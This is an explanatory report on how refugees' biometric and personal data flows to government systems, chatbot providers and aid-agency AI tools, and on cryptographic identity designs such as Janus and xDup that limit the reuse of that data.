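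DHS started using the app before it had finished assessing the risks. According to EPIC and other groups, the internal analysis found that a full privacy impact assessment was required, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided "existing privacy documentation is sufficient". ICE's inventory entry from January 2026, eight months after launch, lists the testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeal process as "in-progress". The White House budget office had told agencies to stop using high-impact AI systems that did not meet its minimum requirements by 3 April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS did not publish an update until July. The update filled in most of the missing risk information across the department's systems, but critics asked what had happened with those systems between April and July.

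### What data shaped the software?

ICE states in its inventory entry that it "does not own and did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app. It says that CBP "owns and operates these models" and that NEC is CBP's vendor, and it refers readers to CBP's entry for details. ICE's statement does not rule out training by CBP or NEC.

WIRED reported that CBP's entry lists vetting, border-crossing and trusted-traveller information as the data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the system, but does not specify which of these CBP did. Trusted travellers are people who sign up for faster border checks. DHS uses "vetting" for its security checks on refugees and many other people, so the data may or may not include refugees' photographs.

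Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes other entries in the inventory for systems that use operational data to refine or assess identity matching. The article suggests that these descriptions fit adjusting thresholds and monitoring performance. For example, if CBP noticed that the software often mistook one person for another in poor light, it could raise the score required for a match. This would use people's scans to improve the system without changing the model's parameters. The article raises this as a question and does not claim to know that scans from the street are used this way.

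The 2012 assessment of IDENT also permits "associated testing, training". "Training" probably means training staff, because the assessment was written before deep learning transformed face recognition and lists the word beside management reporting. "Testing" is easier to apply to algorithms, and some of the photographs in NIST's tests came from the office that runs IDENT. Immigrants' photographs therefore helped establish the reputation of NEC, whose software is now used to search for immigrants. NEC's algorithms have consistently ranked among the most accurate in those tests, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new*.

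### Can the app find a record from a refugee camp?

The fingerprint route is more direct than the face route. UNHCR sends fingerprints to IDENT, and the app searches IDENT when the face search fails. DHS could exclude UNHCR's records by filtering them out or denying ICE permission to see them, since IDENT's rules require USCIS's approval for sharing, but no such exclusion is publicly known. An officer can therefore very probably reach the records by fingerprint.

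The route for face images is less certain. ICE's inventory entry names two systems, "TVSI" and "ATS-C", and the second appears to be part of the Automated Targeting System. DHS's *Automated Targeting System* states that this system can consult IDENT without copying its data, so the photographs that NEC's software compares may not include every photograph in IDENT. If the figure of 200 million images is right, the app's collection had fewer face images than IDENT had people in 2019, and it may leave many of them out. But 200 million is a round number, and some people in IDENT may have only fingerprints on file.

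| Link from camp to app | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UNHCR takes biometrics at registration | Documented | UNHCR's guidance |
| UNHCR sends those of resettlement candidates to IDENT | Documented | The 2019 agreement and DHS's privacy assessment |
| DHS may keep records of people it never admits | Documented | DHS's privacy assessment |
| Mobile Fortify can search IDENT by fingerprint | Documented | The app's privacy analysis |
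| Fingerprint searches include UNHCR's records | Inferred | They are in IDENT, and no exclusion is known |
| Face searches include UNHCR's photographs | Inferred, with less confidence | CBP's systems can consult IDENT, but the set of faces searched is unclear |
| An officer has identified someone from a UNHCR record | Not shown | No known case |
| CBP or NEC trained software on UNHCR's records | Not shown | CBP's categories are too broad to tell |

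Mobile Fortify does not scan irises, so it cannot search the iris scans UNHCR supplied, but that could change. WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS wanted a single system to compare faces, fingerprints and irises across its agencies, for uses that include detention and deportation. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED questioned whether this would work, because DHS would have to convert old records or build software to connect incompatible systems. If DHS succeeded, an officer in Minneapolis could use an iris scan taken from a child in a Kenyan camp to help identify her as an adult.

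### Operation PARRIS

Admitted refugees have a legal right to live in the United States, but recent policy has made that right less secure. In November 2025 USCIS ordered a re-examination of about 233,000 refugees who had arrived between January 2021 and February 2025, and stopped approving their applications for permanent residence (green cards). Operation PARRIS (Post-Admission Refugee Reverification and Integrity Strengthening) followed in Minnesota in January 2026, initially targeting about 5,600 refugees who did not yet have green cards. Officers arrested some of them and flew some to Texas for questioning.

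The government based the arrests on a disputed reading of a US law that requires refugees who are not permanent residents after a year to return to the "custody" of DHS for inspection. It took "custody" to mean that it could detain them. But refugees cannot become permanent residents until they have been in the country a year, so on this reading almost every refugee could face arrest on the first day they qualified for a green card.

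Courts have ruled against the government several times. On 28 January, Judge John Tunheim temporarily barred it from arresting these refugees in Minnesota and ordered it to release those it was holding, but he let the reviews of their cases continue. He issued a longer-lasting injunction in February. LAist's *Judge strikes down Trump administration policy that allows detention of refugees* (2026) reports that on 4 December a federal judge struck down the wider detention policy, which could have put tens of thousands of refugees in detention. IRAP's *Appeals Court Rules Terminations of Refugee Status are Subject to Judicial Review* reports that, in a separate case, an appeals court held that courts can review decisions to end someone's refugee status. These rulings concerned detention and legal status, and none is known to have required DHS to delete biometrics.

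There is no public evidence that biometrics from UNHCR played any part in Operation PARRIS, and the government had little need for them. USCIS already had these refugees' names, photographs, fingerprints and case files. Refugees must also tell the agency when they move, so officers could find them by address without using face recognition.

Officers were using Mobile Fortify in Minnesota at the same time. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes the app as integral to Operation Metro Surge, a much larger immigration campaign that sent thousands of federal officers to the state. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests. An officer may well have scanned a refugee during either operation, but a match would more likely have come from a photograph that US officials took before or after the refugee's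 arrival than from one taken in a camp.

Gurmu and her co-authors argue that such tools disproportionately harm Black migrants. Minnesota has a large Somali community, and in NIST's 2019 study almost every one-to-one matching algorithm had its highest false match rates on Somali faces. This finding is a good reason to demand test results for the NEC software in Mobile Fortify, but it doesn't establish how often the current version makes false matches.

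### Fraud, security and the refugees' reply

The government justifies re-examining refugees by arguing that the previous administration put speed and numbers ahead of careful interviews. It also presented Minnesota as a centre of fraud. A resettlement programme can make mistakes, and a government that finds evidence of a false claim has good reason to reopen the case.

Refugee organisations reply that refugees are already the most thoroughly vetted immigrants in the country. Human Rights First's *Understanding U.S. Security Screening for Asylum and Refugee Programs* (2025) sets out the existing screening. The checks DHS described in 2017 are extensive:

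- Before the interview, the State Department checks names against its watchlist, and intelligence agencies check applicants' details against their own records.
- USCIS interviews each applicant in person and sends their fingerprints to the FBI and the military.
- Officials screen approved refugees again before the flight and on arrival, when they can compare their fingerprints with those taken overseas.

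The 2019 arrangement strengthens this reply. Everyone in the group of 233,000 arrived at least two years after UNHCR began sending biometrics, so for most of them DHS should have had fingerprints from the camp as well as its own. If "unbroken continuity of identity" works as USCIS promised, DHS should have caught people who took someone else's place. Biometrics cannot show whether a refugee told the truth about being persecuted, so the arrangement leaves some doubts about earlier decisions unresolved, but searching the biometrics again would also do little to help the government check the claims it says it wants to check.

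Preventing fraud is also a much stronger reason to collect biometrics than to keep them indefinitely. DHS needs the biometrics from the camp until it has confirmed that the right person has arrived. Once someone withdraws and has no prospect of resettlement, there is no arrival to verify. DHS might still want the record in case the person applies again under another name. That concern is reasonable for a few years, but it is a weak reason to keep a child's fingerprints for decades in a database that police can search.

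## 2023–2026: chatbots and language models in aid work

An aid worker can send a refugee's case notes to an AI company by pasting them into a chatbot, without the kind of formal agreement UNHCR needed to send refugees' biometrics to the US government. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in late 2022, run on large language models. These models learn to write by training on enormous amounts of text, which can include earlier users' conversations. Aid agencies have also started to build assistants for displaced people on the same companies' models and to run AI on their own registration records.

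### Case notes in public chatbots

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, a nonprofit that owns an AI platform for the sector, have surveyed humanitarian workers twice. They published the results as *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) and *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026).

| | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
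|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 2,539 | 1,729 |
| Have used AI for work | 93% | 95% |
| Use it daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| Use commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot | 69% | 68% |
| Work for an organisation with a formal AI policy | 22% | 23% |

In 2026, only 13% of respondents from local organisations reported having a policy, compared with 31% at international charities and 39% at UN agencies. Yet staff of local organisations were the most likely to use AI every day.

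The small rise in policies could easily be chance, since a difference of 1.5 percentage points would be only slightly more than one standard error even if both samples had been random. People chose to take part, many through an online learning platform, so the figures probably exaggerate how many aid workers use AI.

The published results also don't give the share of people who have put personal data into a chatbot. Respondents mostly use these tools to write, research, summarise and translate. Much of that work needs no personal data, but translating an interview or summarising a case file usually does. *Utilising AI and Emerging Technologies in Humanitarian Operations* (Gilbert, 2025), a research paper for UNHCR, notes that people seeking protection may have to disclose their religion, sexual orientation, military service, and whether they have been tortured or raped.

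Some aid workers take care not to share personal data with chatbots. One in Yemen told the Humanitarian Leadership Academy that their team uses AI to create a spreadsheet template for finding duplicate names, but never uploads the list of names. This method is sensible, but the chatbot does not require other workers to follow it.

The two best-documented leaks come from Australian state governments, not aid agencies. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by Victoria's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes how a worker entered a family's names and risk assessments into ChatGPT while drafting a report for the Children's Court. The parents faced charges of sexual offences. The finished report listed a toy that had reportedly played a part in the abuse as one of the parents' strengths, though the mistake did not change the court's decision.

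OVIC found that the worker had disclosed the family's information to OpenAI, which could then decide how to use it. A review of a year of cases from the worker's whole unit found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis*, by the human rights lawyer Nhando (2026), overstates the finding by attributing all 100 cases to the one worker. Nearly 900 department employees opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but the department could not tell what they had typed. OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026.

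The other case involved people seeking help after the 2022 floods in New South Wales. In March 2025 a temporary employee uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The spreadsheet contained details of 2,031 people, including addresses, dates of birth and some health information. When the authority first announced the breach, Information Age (2025) reported a figure of up to 3,000 people. The authority has found no evidence that the data is publicly available, but a company could train a model on a file without publishing it.

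In these cases, data from people who depended on the state for protection or housing reached an AI company. Neither investigation reported that a model had been trained on the data. Whether OpenAI was allowed to train models on it would have depended mainly on the account type and one privacy setting.

### Personal and business accounts

AI companies generally treat personal accounts differently from business ones. The NSW Information and Privacy Commission's *Privacy risks associated with the use of generative AI tools* warns that companies often train on data from individual accounts, including paid ones, unless the user opts out. An aid worker who personally pays for a chatbot subscription may therefore get no more protection from training than someone with a free account.

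OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* set out most of the consumer terms below. These terms are recent, except for Microsoft's, which date from December 2025.

| Company | Personal account: training on chats | Personal account: how long the company keeps them | Business account: training |
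|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Up to five years for training if allowed; otherwise up to 30 days after the user deletes them | No, by default |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default; up to three years if a human reviewer has read them | Not without Google having permission |
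| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | Not for Microsoft's foundation models |

Opting out of training mostly protects future conversations. OpenAI stops training on new chats, and Microsoft excludes only future activity. Anthropic also stops using old chats for future training, but they remain in any model already trained on them. If an aid worker pastes a case file into a chatbot and opts out a month later, the company may already have used the file for training.

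Privacy safeguards for chatbot users don't always protect the people whose information those users enter. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which hides the aid worker's identity but not a refugee's name in the text. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data but, as with the helpline transcripts that Loris used, names are much easier to remove than the details of a life story that make someone recognisable.

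A chatbot provider can also change its terms while an agency keeps using the product in the same way. Anthropic (2025) gave existing consumer users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether it could train its models on their new or resumed chats. Account holders made this decision even for chats about other people.

AI agents, which can take actions on a user's behalf, may soon be a bigger problem than pasting. In the January 2026 survey, 30% of respondents were using them. If a worker gives an agent access to a folder of case files, the agent may send some of those files to the model without the worker choosing each one.

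### One message from a refugee's phone

Some organisations have built, or tried to build, assistants that displaced people can use themselves. RSN's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* describes a trial chatbot that grew out of RSN's work with a Turkish group on refugees' legal protection. Suppose a charity in Turkey runs a finished assistant of this kind. A Syrian woman asks it by text message whether she can work after her permit expires, and mentions that her husband deserted from the army. Her message might travel like this:

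1. Her phone keeps a copy, and the messaging company carries the text to the charity. Even if the company cannot read it, it may record that she contacted the charity and when.
2. The charity's software receives the message with her phone number, and may save both in a case file. The charity's own rules determine how long it keeps them.
3. A cloud company runs the charity's server and stores its database and backups. This is hosting.
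4. The charity's software adds instructions, and perhaps passages of Turkish law, and sends everything to the company that provides the language model. The charity can remove her phone number first. It would be harder to remove the desertion, which might matter to the answer.
5. The model generates a reply, which travels back along the same route and leaves more copies.

The data a model provider keeps depends on the product the charity chose. OpenAI does not train on messages sent through its API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, unless the charity opts in. By default, it keeps these messages for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse. Some features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, keep data until the charity deletes it.

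Even with a 30-day retention limit, a message can stay in the logs for more than 30 days after it was first sent. Models normally have no access to earlier requests, so chat software often sends the previous messages again with each new one. If the woman first writes on 1 March and asks a follow-up question on 20 March, a copy of her first message could stay in the logs until 19 April.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar 30-day limit for its API, but the company can keep a chat for up to two years if its safety software flags the chat as violating the usage policy. Refugees write about bombings, smuggling and sexual violence, so their messages might set off the software more often than other people's, although there is no published evidence that they do.

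Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps almost none of their data. OpenAI has to approve these customers and still keeps some data, such as images that its software flags as possible child abuse. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It requires this because some attacks are visible only across many requests. If the charity uses one of these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the copy stays with the cloud company, which could then hold the woman's message in both the charity's database and the model's logs.

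Under these terms, the provider may process, store and sometimes read her message, but not train on it unless the charity agrees. No public evidence shows that a provider has broken this rule with messages from refugees, but outsiders have little way to check. The charity could itself use old conversations to test or improve its assistant, and the woman would have no reason to expect that unless the charity told her.

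An international organisation in Lebanon kept data from its staff assistant away from AI companies by running an open-source model, which anyone can download, on its own server without the internet. Its technicians trained the model further on the organisation's procedures and security rules. The assistant records what users ask so that it can keep improving, which means staff questions about a refugee could still become training data inside the organisation.

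People seem to care about such details. Another organisation built a chatbot on Microsoft software to train people who look after children in Africa. It told the Humanitarian Leadership Academy that uptake rose by about 600% after it explained that the chatbot was anonymous. But for the woman in Turkey, a wrong answer may be more dangerous than having her question stored. Nhando reports that independent testers found inaccurate or misleading legal information in the Irish justice department's chatbots, one of which served asylum seekers.

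### Speech as training data

Language models perform poorly in many of the languages that displaced people speak, partly because companies have little text or speech in them to train on. To help fill this gap, CLEAR Global, a nonprofit formerly called Translators without Borders, has collected translated sentences and voice recordings for the stated purpose of training AI. The data includes material in Hausa and Kanuri, languages spoken in north-eastern Nigeria, where the conflict with the armed group Boko Haram has driven many people from their homes.

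The licence on a collection of voice recordings determines what companies may do with it. If the licence requires only credit, any company can train a commercial product on the recordings. A non-commercial licence forbids that, but it may also keep the language out of the translation app that refugees already have on their phones. Under either licence, a speaker can't easily withdraw, because other people may have copied her recording. Her voice could also identify her even without her name. The speaker's position when she agreed matters at least as much as the licence, because a volunteer reading sentences aloud can refuse far more easily than someone who believes that her food depends on taking part.

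Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used dialect recognition software since 2017 to help check where asylum applicants without documents come from. The applicant describes a picture aloud, and the software estimates how likely the speech is to belong to each of several languages or dialects. Dialects cross borders, so a high score for Levantine Arabic would fit someone from either Syria or Lebanon.

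Software like this has to be trained on recordings already labelled by dialect. Developers can buy these from a speech archive, pay volunteers to record them or use applicants' own interviews. The office records applicants, but that does not prove it used their interviews as training data. If it did, and labelled each recording with the origin it had accepted in the asylum decision, the software would learn from any wrong decisions and could then appear to confirm similar ones.

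A local organisation in Afghanistan provides a clearer example of a model that learned from people receiving help. According to the 2025 survey report, it analyses voice recordings and handwritten notes from women in its rural training courses. It also combines their ages, education and number of dependants with past attendance to predict who might drop out. The organisation changed course times and provided childcare and transport, and reports a 30% increase in completion rates. Childcare would probably have helped without any AI, so the software's contribution is unclear. The organisation at least used the women's data to improve their courses, and there is no sign that a company received it to develop a product.

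### WFP's search for duplicates

WFP now runs AI on the records of the people it feeds. Its *Every meal counts* describes the Enterprise Deduplication Service, which compares names and photographs to find people who may have registered twice. When two records look alike, the system flags them and a staff member decides what to do. WFP plans to add biometrics such as fingerprints.

WFP names no vendor and says it built the service on open-source AI models that need no licence fees. This suggests that WFP or a contractor assembled the system from models that others had trained. If the system runs on machines that WFP controls, the models' developers do not need to receive any photographs. Developers have often trained open face recognition models on pictures from the web, and the people in those pictures may not have agreed to it either. WFP does not say whose pictures were used to train the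 models it chose, or whether it adjusted the models using photographs of aid recipients.

The photographs are certainly in a search gallery, because the software compares people's faces with those in other records. They have probably also served as evaluation data, since WFP has run pilots and measured the results. They may have been used for training, but no company is known to have received them.

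WFP reports that the service saved more than $431,000 in six months in Mali in 2025, or about 616,000 meals at its estimated cost of 70 cents each. It expects to save at least $4.7 million in 2026. It also says the system costs up to 50% less than other biometric products and does not require people to remove veils or turbans. These gains are useful to an agency short of money, but WFP does not explain how it calculated the savings or give an error rate.

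The error rate determines whether staff can check every match. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 1 million faces would have a 63% chance of wrongly flagging a newcomer. If 10,000 new people registered in a day, staff would have to review about 6,300 of them, which would take 210 hours at two minutes each. WFP can reduce the number of reviews by also requiring similar names, but it would then miss people who registered twice under different names.

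WFP has piloted the system in several countries, including Somalia, and most algorithms in NIST's 2019 tests made the most errors on Somali faces. WFP's models may be much more accurate, but WFP should publish results for each country before it uses the models to decide whose records to question.

### Shrinking budgets and the critics

Much of the pressure to use AI comes from a lack of money. International humanitarian aid fell by 11% in 2024, the largest cut on record, according to figures cited by the Academy. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". Barham Salih, the head of UNHCR, has argued that AI could leave staff more time to protect people, according to a UNHCR article that also describes the agency's own AI assistant, SHAPE. Access Now's *Buyer beware* says that some charities turn to chatbots because they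 cannot reach people in person.

Aid workers increasingly think the tools help. In a January 2026 survey by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, 65% of respondents said AI had made their work more efficient, up from 47% eight months earlier. The survey did not measure time saved, but staff who find AI useful are unlikely to stop using it because a policy forbids it. Getting a translation in seconds can also matter a great deal to someone whose language nobody in the office speaks.

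Nhando mainly objects that people under humanitarian duress cannot validly consent to AI processing their data. The same objection applies to paper forms, and agencies cannot help people without recording something about them. The objection is stronger against letting a company train on the data, because refugees do not need that to get food. Gilbert is concerned about groups, which case notes can expose just as WFP's totals can. Removing names before pasting in the notes would not protect a persecuted group if the notes showed where its members were sheltering.

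Agencies also have little control over what other work their suppliers later take on. Nhando points out that OpenAI was building tools for children in crisis zones with the International Rescue Committee in 2024, and later won a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. A charity can therefore end up with a military supplier without having chosen one, though the contract does not mean that children's data reached the military. WFP's critics see the same problem in its work with Palantir.

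The organisations with the least money are often the least protected. Nhando cites Access Now's finding that many small organisations rely on free or cheap AI services, which lack the protections of business accounts. Banning AI would cost them nothing, but staff might use it anyway. Some regular users in the 2025 survey already worked for organisations that had no intention of adopting it. OVIC's technical block is a better answer than a ban for work as sensitive as child protection. For most other tasks, donors could probably protect more people by paying for business accounts that staff are willing to use.

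## Identity systems designed to prevent reuse

A business chatbot account protects a refugee's case notes only if the AI company keeps to its terms. Some identity systems depend less on such promises because the aid agency never collects the data a company might want to reuse. Cryptographers have designed several of these systems with the ICRC, which often works where hardware is basic and internet connections are poor.

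### Biometrics on a card

Under its 2019 policy, the ICRC may give people who receive aid a card that verifies their biometrics, provided they hold the card themselves and the ICRC keeps no biometric database. At enrolment, a scanner reads a woman's fingerprint, software turns the image into a template, and staff save the template on her card and delete the image. When she collects food, she inserts the card and puts her finger on a scanner. In the safest version, the card itself compares the new scan with its template and sends the food station only the result, match or no match.

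One-to-one matching compares a person's fingerprint only with the template on their card, so errors don't multiply as the programme grows. If the card sends its template to the reader for matching, whoever runs the reader could copy every template and rebuild a central database after a few distributions. Matching on the card prevents this, but the scanner still captures each new fingerprint, so a supplier whose scanners secretly saved the images would soon have a training set.

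If a woman loses her card, which holds the only copy of her biometric template, the agency has to cancel it, confirm her identity another way and scan her again. The agency also cannot use the cards to detect duplicate registrations, because someone who registered twice can leave the first card at home. The ICRC (2021) acknowledged this limitation and said its position was partly due to a lack of technology to protect biometrics stored elsewhere.

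### Protected templates and separate identifiers

Websites usually protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled string that changes completely if one letter of the password changes. Hashing does not work for fingerprints, because two scans of the same finger always differ slightly and would produce unrelated hashes. A protected template has to tolerate these differences and also have three properties:

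- **Irreversible:** nobody can recover the original scan or template from it.
- **Unlinkable:** protected templates of the same finger in two databases look unrelated.
- **Replaceable:** if someone steals it, the agency can cancel it and make a new one from the same finger.

One method, called a fuzzy commitment, mixes the scan with a random secret. Suppose the secret is a single 1, which the software writes three times as 111, and the scan produces 010. The software stores 101, which marks the places where the two strings differ. Next month a slightly different scan gives 011. Comparing it with the stored 101 in the same way gives 110, and since most of these digits are 1s, the software recovers the secret. A real system uses far longer strings and checks the recovered secret against a hash. The agency can replace the template by picking a new secret.

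IrisGuard's "permuted" templates in Jordan seem to have a similar aim. However, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) note in *Janus* that protected biometric systems often make too many errors for aid work. Making templates irreversible also does not stop searches, because someone with the whole database and a new scan of a woman's finger can compare the scan with each template until one matches.

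Giving a person a separate identifier for each programme addresses a different risk, that someone will combine databases. A card can hold one secret and use it to compute one number for a food programme and another for a clinic. Neither can work out the other's number, so the numbers cannot be used to join their records. But the records could still be linked through names, dates of birth or unprotected biometrics, which act as a common identifier wherever they are collected.

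The Engine Room (2023) distinguishes general identity systems, such as national IDs, from single-purpose ones, and classes most humanitarian systems as single-purpose. A food programme therefore rarely needs an identifier that works elsewhere. UNHCR has a stronger case for a lasting identifier because it has a mandate to give displaced and stateless people legal identity documents.

### Collecting food without giving a name

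Wang, Lueks and colleagues (2023), in *Not Yet Another Digital ID*, designed a card system that lets a household collect its ration once per round without telling the food station who it is. It works like this:

1. Registration staff decide what the household should get, perhaps with help from village elders, and write the amount to a card. The card generates a random household secret.
2. Staff copy the secret to other family members' cards, so that any of them can collect the food. They should do this before distributions begin, because a later copy would let its holder recognise the household's visits.
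3. At the food station, the card receives the number of the current round and a list of cancelled households. It stops if its own household is on the list.
4. The card combines the secret with the round number to produce a tag. It sends the station the tag, the ration and a digital signature.
5. The station checks the signature and whether it has seen the tag before. If the tag is new, staff hand over the food.

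If a woman's card produces the tag 7F3A in March, her husband's card will produce 7F3A too, and the station will refuse him. In April both cards will produce a new tag that the station can't connect with the old one. The station doesn't need an internet connection.

Wang and colleagues assume that recipients may try to get extra food and that everyone else may try to track their visits. They prove that the tags do not reveal who collected food, even to the registration office. But the proof only compares households with the same ration, so if one household gets nine bags of rice and all the others get five, the station can recognise it every month.

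The registration office still knows who is in the programme because it has to decide who qualifies. The system also relies on nobody breaking into a card, because every card contains the same signing key. A thief who extracted the key could forge claims for food, although this would not reveal other households' visits. A second version runs on recipients' smartphones and gives each phone its own credential instead of a shared key.

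On an ordinary smart card, registration took less than a tenth of a second. Collecting food took about 0.8 seconds, plus 3.3 seconds to process a list of 512 cancelled households. Processing takes longer as the list grows, and the list could get long because staff cancel and reissue a household's cards whenever its ration changes. In a programme with 300,000 households, cancelling 1% of them would make each visit take about 20 seconds. The phone version also finished within seconds with 1,024 households on the list.

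Wang and colleagues suggest storing a person's biometrics on their card to stop others from using it, but they did not build or time this part.

### Spending a budget at several shops

Giving out cash often leads aid programmes to adopt biometrics. Clara Setiawan, a cash specialist for the ICRC in Iraq, says cash attracts more scrutiny than food or blankets because people see it as more valuable and easier to steal.

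*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) adapts the card system to budgets that families can spend in local shops. A family's cards cannot communicate with each other, so they all use an encrypted database of balances. When someone buys flour, the card reads and updates the family's balance in a way that hides which record it used. The shop learns only that the buyer is registered and can afford the flour. It can later claim its total sales from the ICRC without identifying anyone. WFP's system in Jordan, by contrast, stores purchases permanently.

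A dishonest shopkeeper could still learn which family made a purchase by restoring an old copy of the balance database. If a family spends its whole budget with one card, the shopkeeper can restore the earlier balance and try the family's other card. Whether that second purchase succeeds can reveal which family made the first. Cards can detect this trick but can't prevent it. The wallet also requires shops to have a connection, and every card contains the key to the balance database, so breaking into one card could expose every family's balance.

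### Janus: finding duplicates by yes or no

The card system relies on each person registering only once. To check this with biometrics, an agency has to store biometric data from people already registered and compare newcomers against it. Janus stores this data in a form that no single office can read. The registration station runs the check with a second computer, the "biometric provider", which the aid organisation keeps somewhere safer, such as its headquarters. The check shows the station only whether the newcomer is already registered.

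EdalatNejad and colleagues built three versions. One splits each template into two strings that look random. For example, if the template is 1011 and the station keeps the random string 0110, the provider gets 1101. Neither string alone reveals anything about the template, but combining them recovers it. Another version keeps the templates inside a protected part of the station's processor, which responds only to requests that the provider has approved.

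They recommend a third version for larger programmes. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The station stores the encrypted templates and the provider holds the key:

1. The station scans the newcomer and computes how far the scan is from each stored template. The results stay encrypted.
2. It hides each result by subtracting a random number, then sends them all to the provider.
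3. The provider decrypts the results but sees only meaningless numbers.
4. The two computers jointly remove the random numbers and compare the distances with the threshold, without showing them to each other. The station receives a yes or no.
5. If the answer is no and staff accept the newcomer, the station encrypts and stores the new template. In either case it deletes the scan.

| Version | People already registered | Two irises | Four fingerprints |
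|---|---|---|---|
| Split templates | 1,000 | 39 seconds, 0.93 GiB | 52 seconds, 2.36 GiB |
| Homomorphic encryption | 8,000 | 40 seconds, 56 MiB | 4.4 seconds, 155 MiB |
| Protected processor | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB |

These figures are the computing time on one processor core and the data exchanged for each newcomer. The connection may be a bigger problem than the computing. At 5 megabits per second, sending 155 MiB would take more than four minutes. With 100,000 people registered, checking one newcomer's fingerprints would require almost 2 GiB if the data grew in proportion. The protected processor avoids these large transfers, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware.

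EdalatNejad and colleagues used random data in place of real biometrics, so they measured speed but not accuracy. They calculate that, at typical error rates, checking a single scan would wrongly flag most newcomers to a programme of 10,000 people. Requiring two irises to match, each with a false match rate of one in 10,000, would reduce this to one newcomer in 10,000, if errors in the two eyes are independent. Registering all 10,000 people would then produce about one false match for every two programmes. But the system would miss more real duplicates, because a bad scan of either eye could hide one.

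A person who is falsely matched faces the same problem as the Afghan returnees in 2002, because the system returns only a "yes", with no name or photograph to check. EdalatNejad and colleagues leave the final decision to staff, who would need another way to resolve such cases, perhaps asking community leaders.

Janus's protection depends on both computers following the protocol and not pooling their data. If an armed group seizes the station, headquarters can switch off the provider and stop all further searches. This would have helped in Afghanistan, where the Taliban captured devices that could be used without anyone's permission. The organisation can also refresh the split templates or encryption keys, so that data stolen from one office cannot be used with data stolen later from the other. Janus makes reuse much harder, but the ICRC would run both sides and could choose to combine their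 data, so the protection still partly depends on the ICRC keeping a promise not to.

### Comparing names across organisations

The ICRC's policy requires staff to establish, before using biometrics, that they cannot achieve their purpose without them. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) offers an alternative for finding people who have registered with several organisations. It cites estimates that up to 15% of registrations are duplicates, far more than the Ethiopian study found within a single registration system.

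Some organisations already exchange hashes of names and dates of birth, but this gives weak protection. Someone with a list of 10,000 plausible names could hash each one with every date of birth in the past century. A laptop could test all of these combinations, about 365 million, and any match would reveal the name and date of birth behind a hash. The method also misses duplicates when a person's name is spelled slightly differently in two records, because the hashes no longer match.

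xDup turns each record into a string of 511 bits, so that "Ahmed" and "Ahmad" produce similar strings. The field office splits the string into two random-looking halves and sends them to two organisations' headquarters. Together, the headquarters find pairs that differ in no more than 132 bits, but neither can read a record or the result. Only the field office can combine the two halves of the answer. A committee with members from each organisation then compares the full records of possible duplicates.

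In a search of 131,072 artificial records, xDup missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.098% of people who were not duplicates. At that rate, a batch of 2,000 newcomers would produce about two false alarms. Rausch and colleagues report that a run at their target size takes three hours, compared with about ten days for an existing secure method. Accuracy could be worse in a camp where many people share names and staff have guessed their birthdays.

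The system cannot catch someone who gives a false name and fools the elders who vouch for newcomers. Someone could also try to register under a neighbour's name to find out whether the neighbour already receives aid.

### What each design blocks

| Design | Hosting | Evaluation | Training | Search gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics only on a card | Possible for names, not biometrics | Blocked for biometrics | Blocked for biometrics | Blocked for biometrics |
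| Protected templates in a database | Possible | Possible by counting matches | Hard without the original scans | Possible with a new scan |
| Separate identifiers | Possible | Possible | Possible within a programme | Harder across programmes |
| Card system for food | Possible for collection records | Possible for planning software | Possible on times and amounts | Blocked for individuals' visits |
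| Wallet | Possible for encrypted balances and sales | Possible for planning software | Possible on sales totals | Blocked for individuals' purchases |
| Janus | Possible for encrypted or split templates | Blocked while the two sides stay separate | Blocked while the two sides stay separate | Limited to yes or no |
| xDup | Possible for split records | Blocked at headquarters | Blocked at headquarters | Limited to possible duplicates |
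| Query logs and contract clauses | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Storing biometrics only on cards gives the strongest protection, because it leaves no central set of images for a supplier to search or use to test or train its systems. This holds only if the scanners delete the images they capture. The agency could check this by inspecting the scanners' software and storage, which is easier than proving what a company did with a database it already had.

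Query logs and contracts are still useful, and the ICRC requires both. But a log only records searches, and the agency can respond only if someone reads it. In 2019, no one was reading WFP's logs of outside users. A contract gives an agency grounds to complain or sue, but the supplier may have trained a model on the data before the agency does either.

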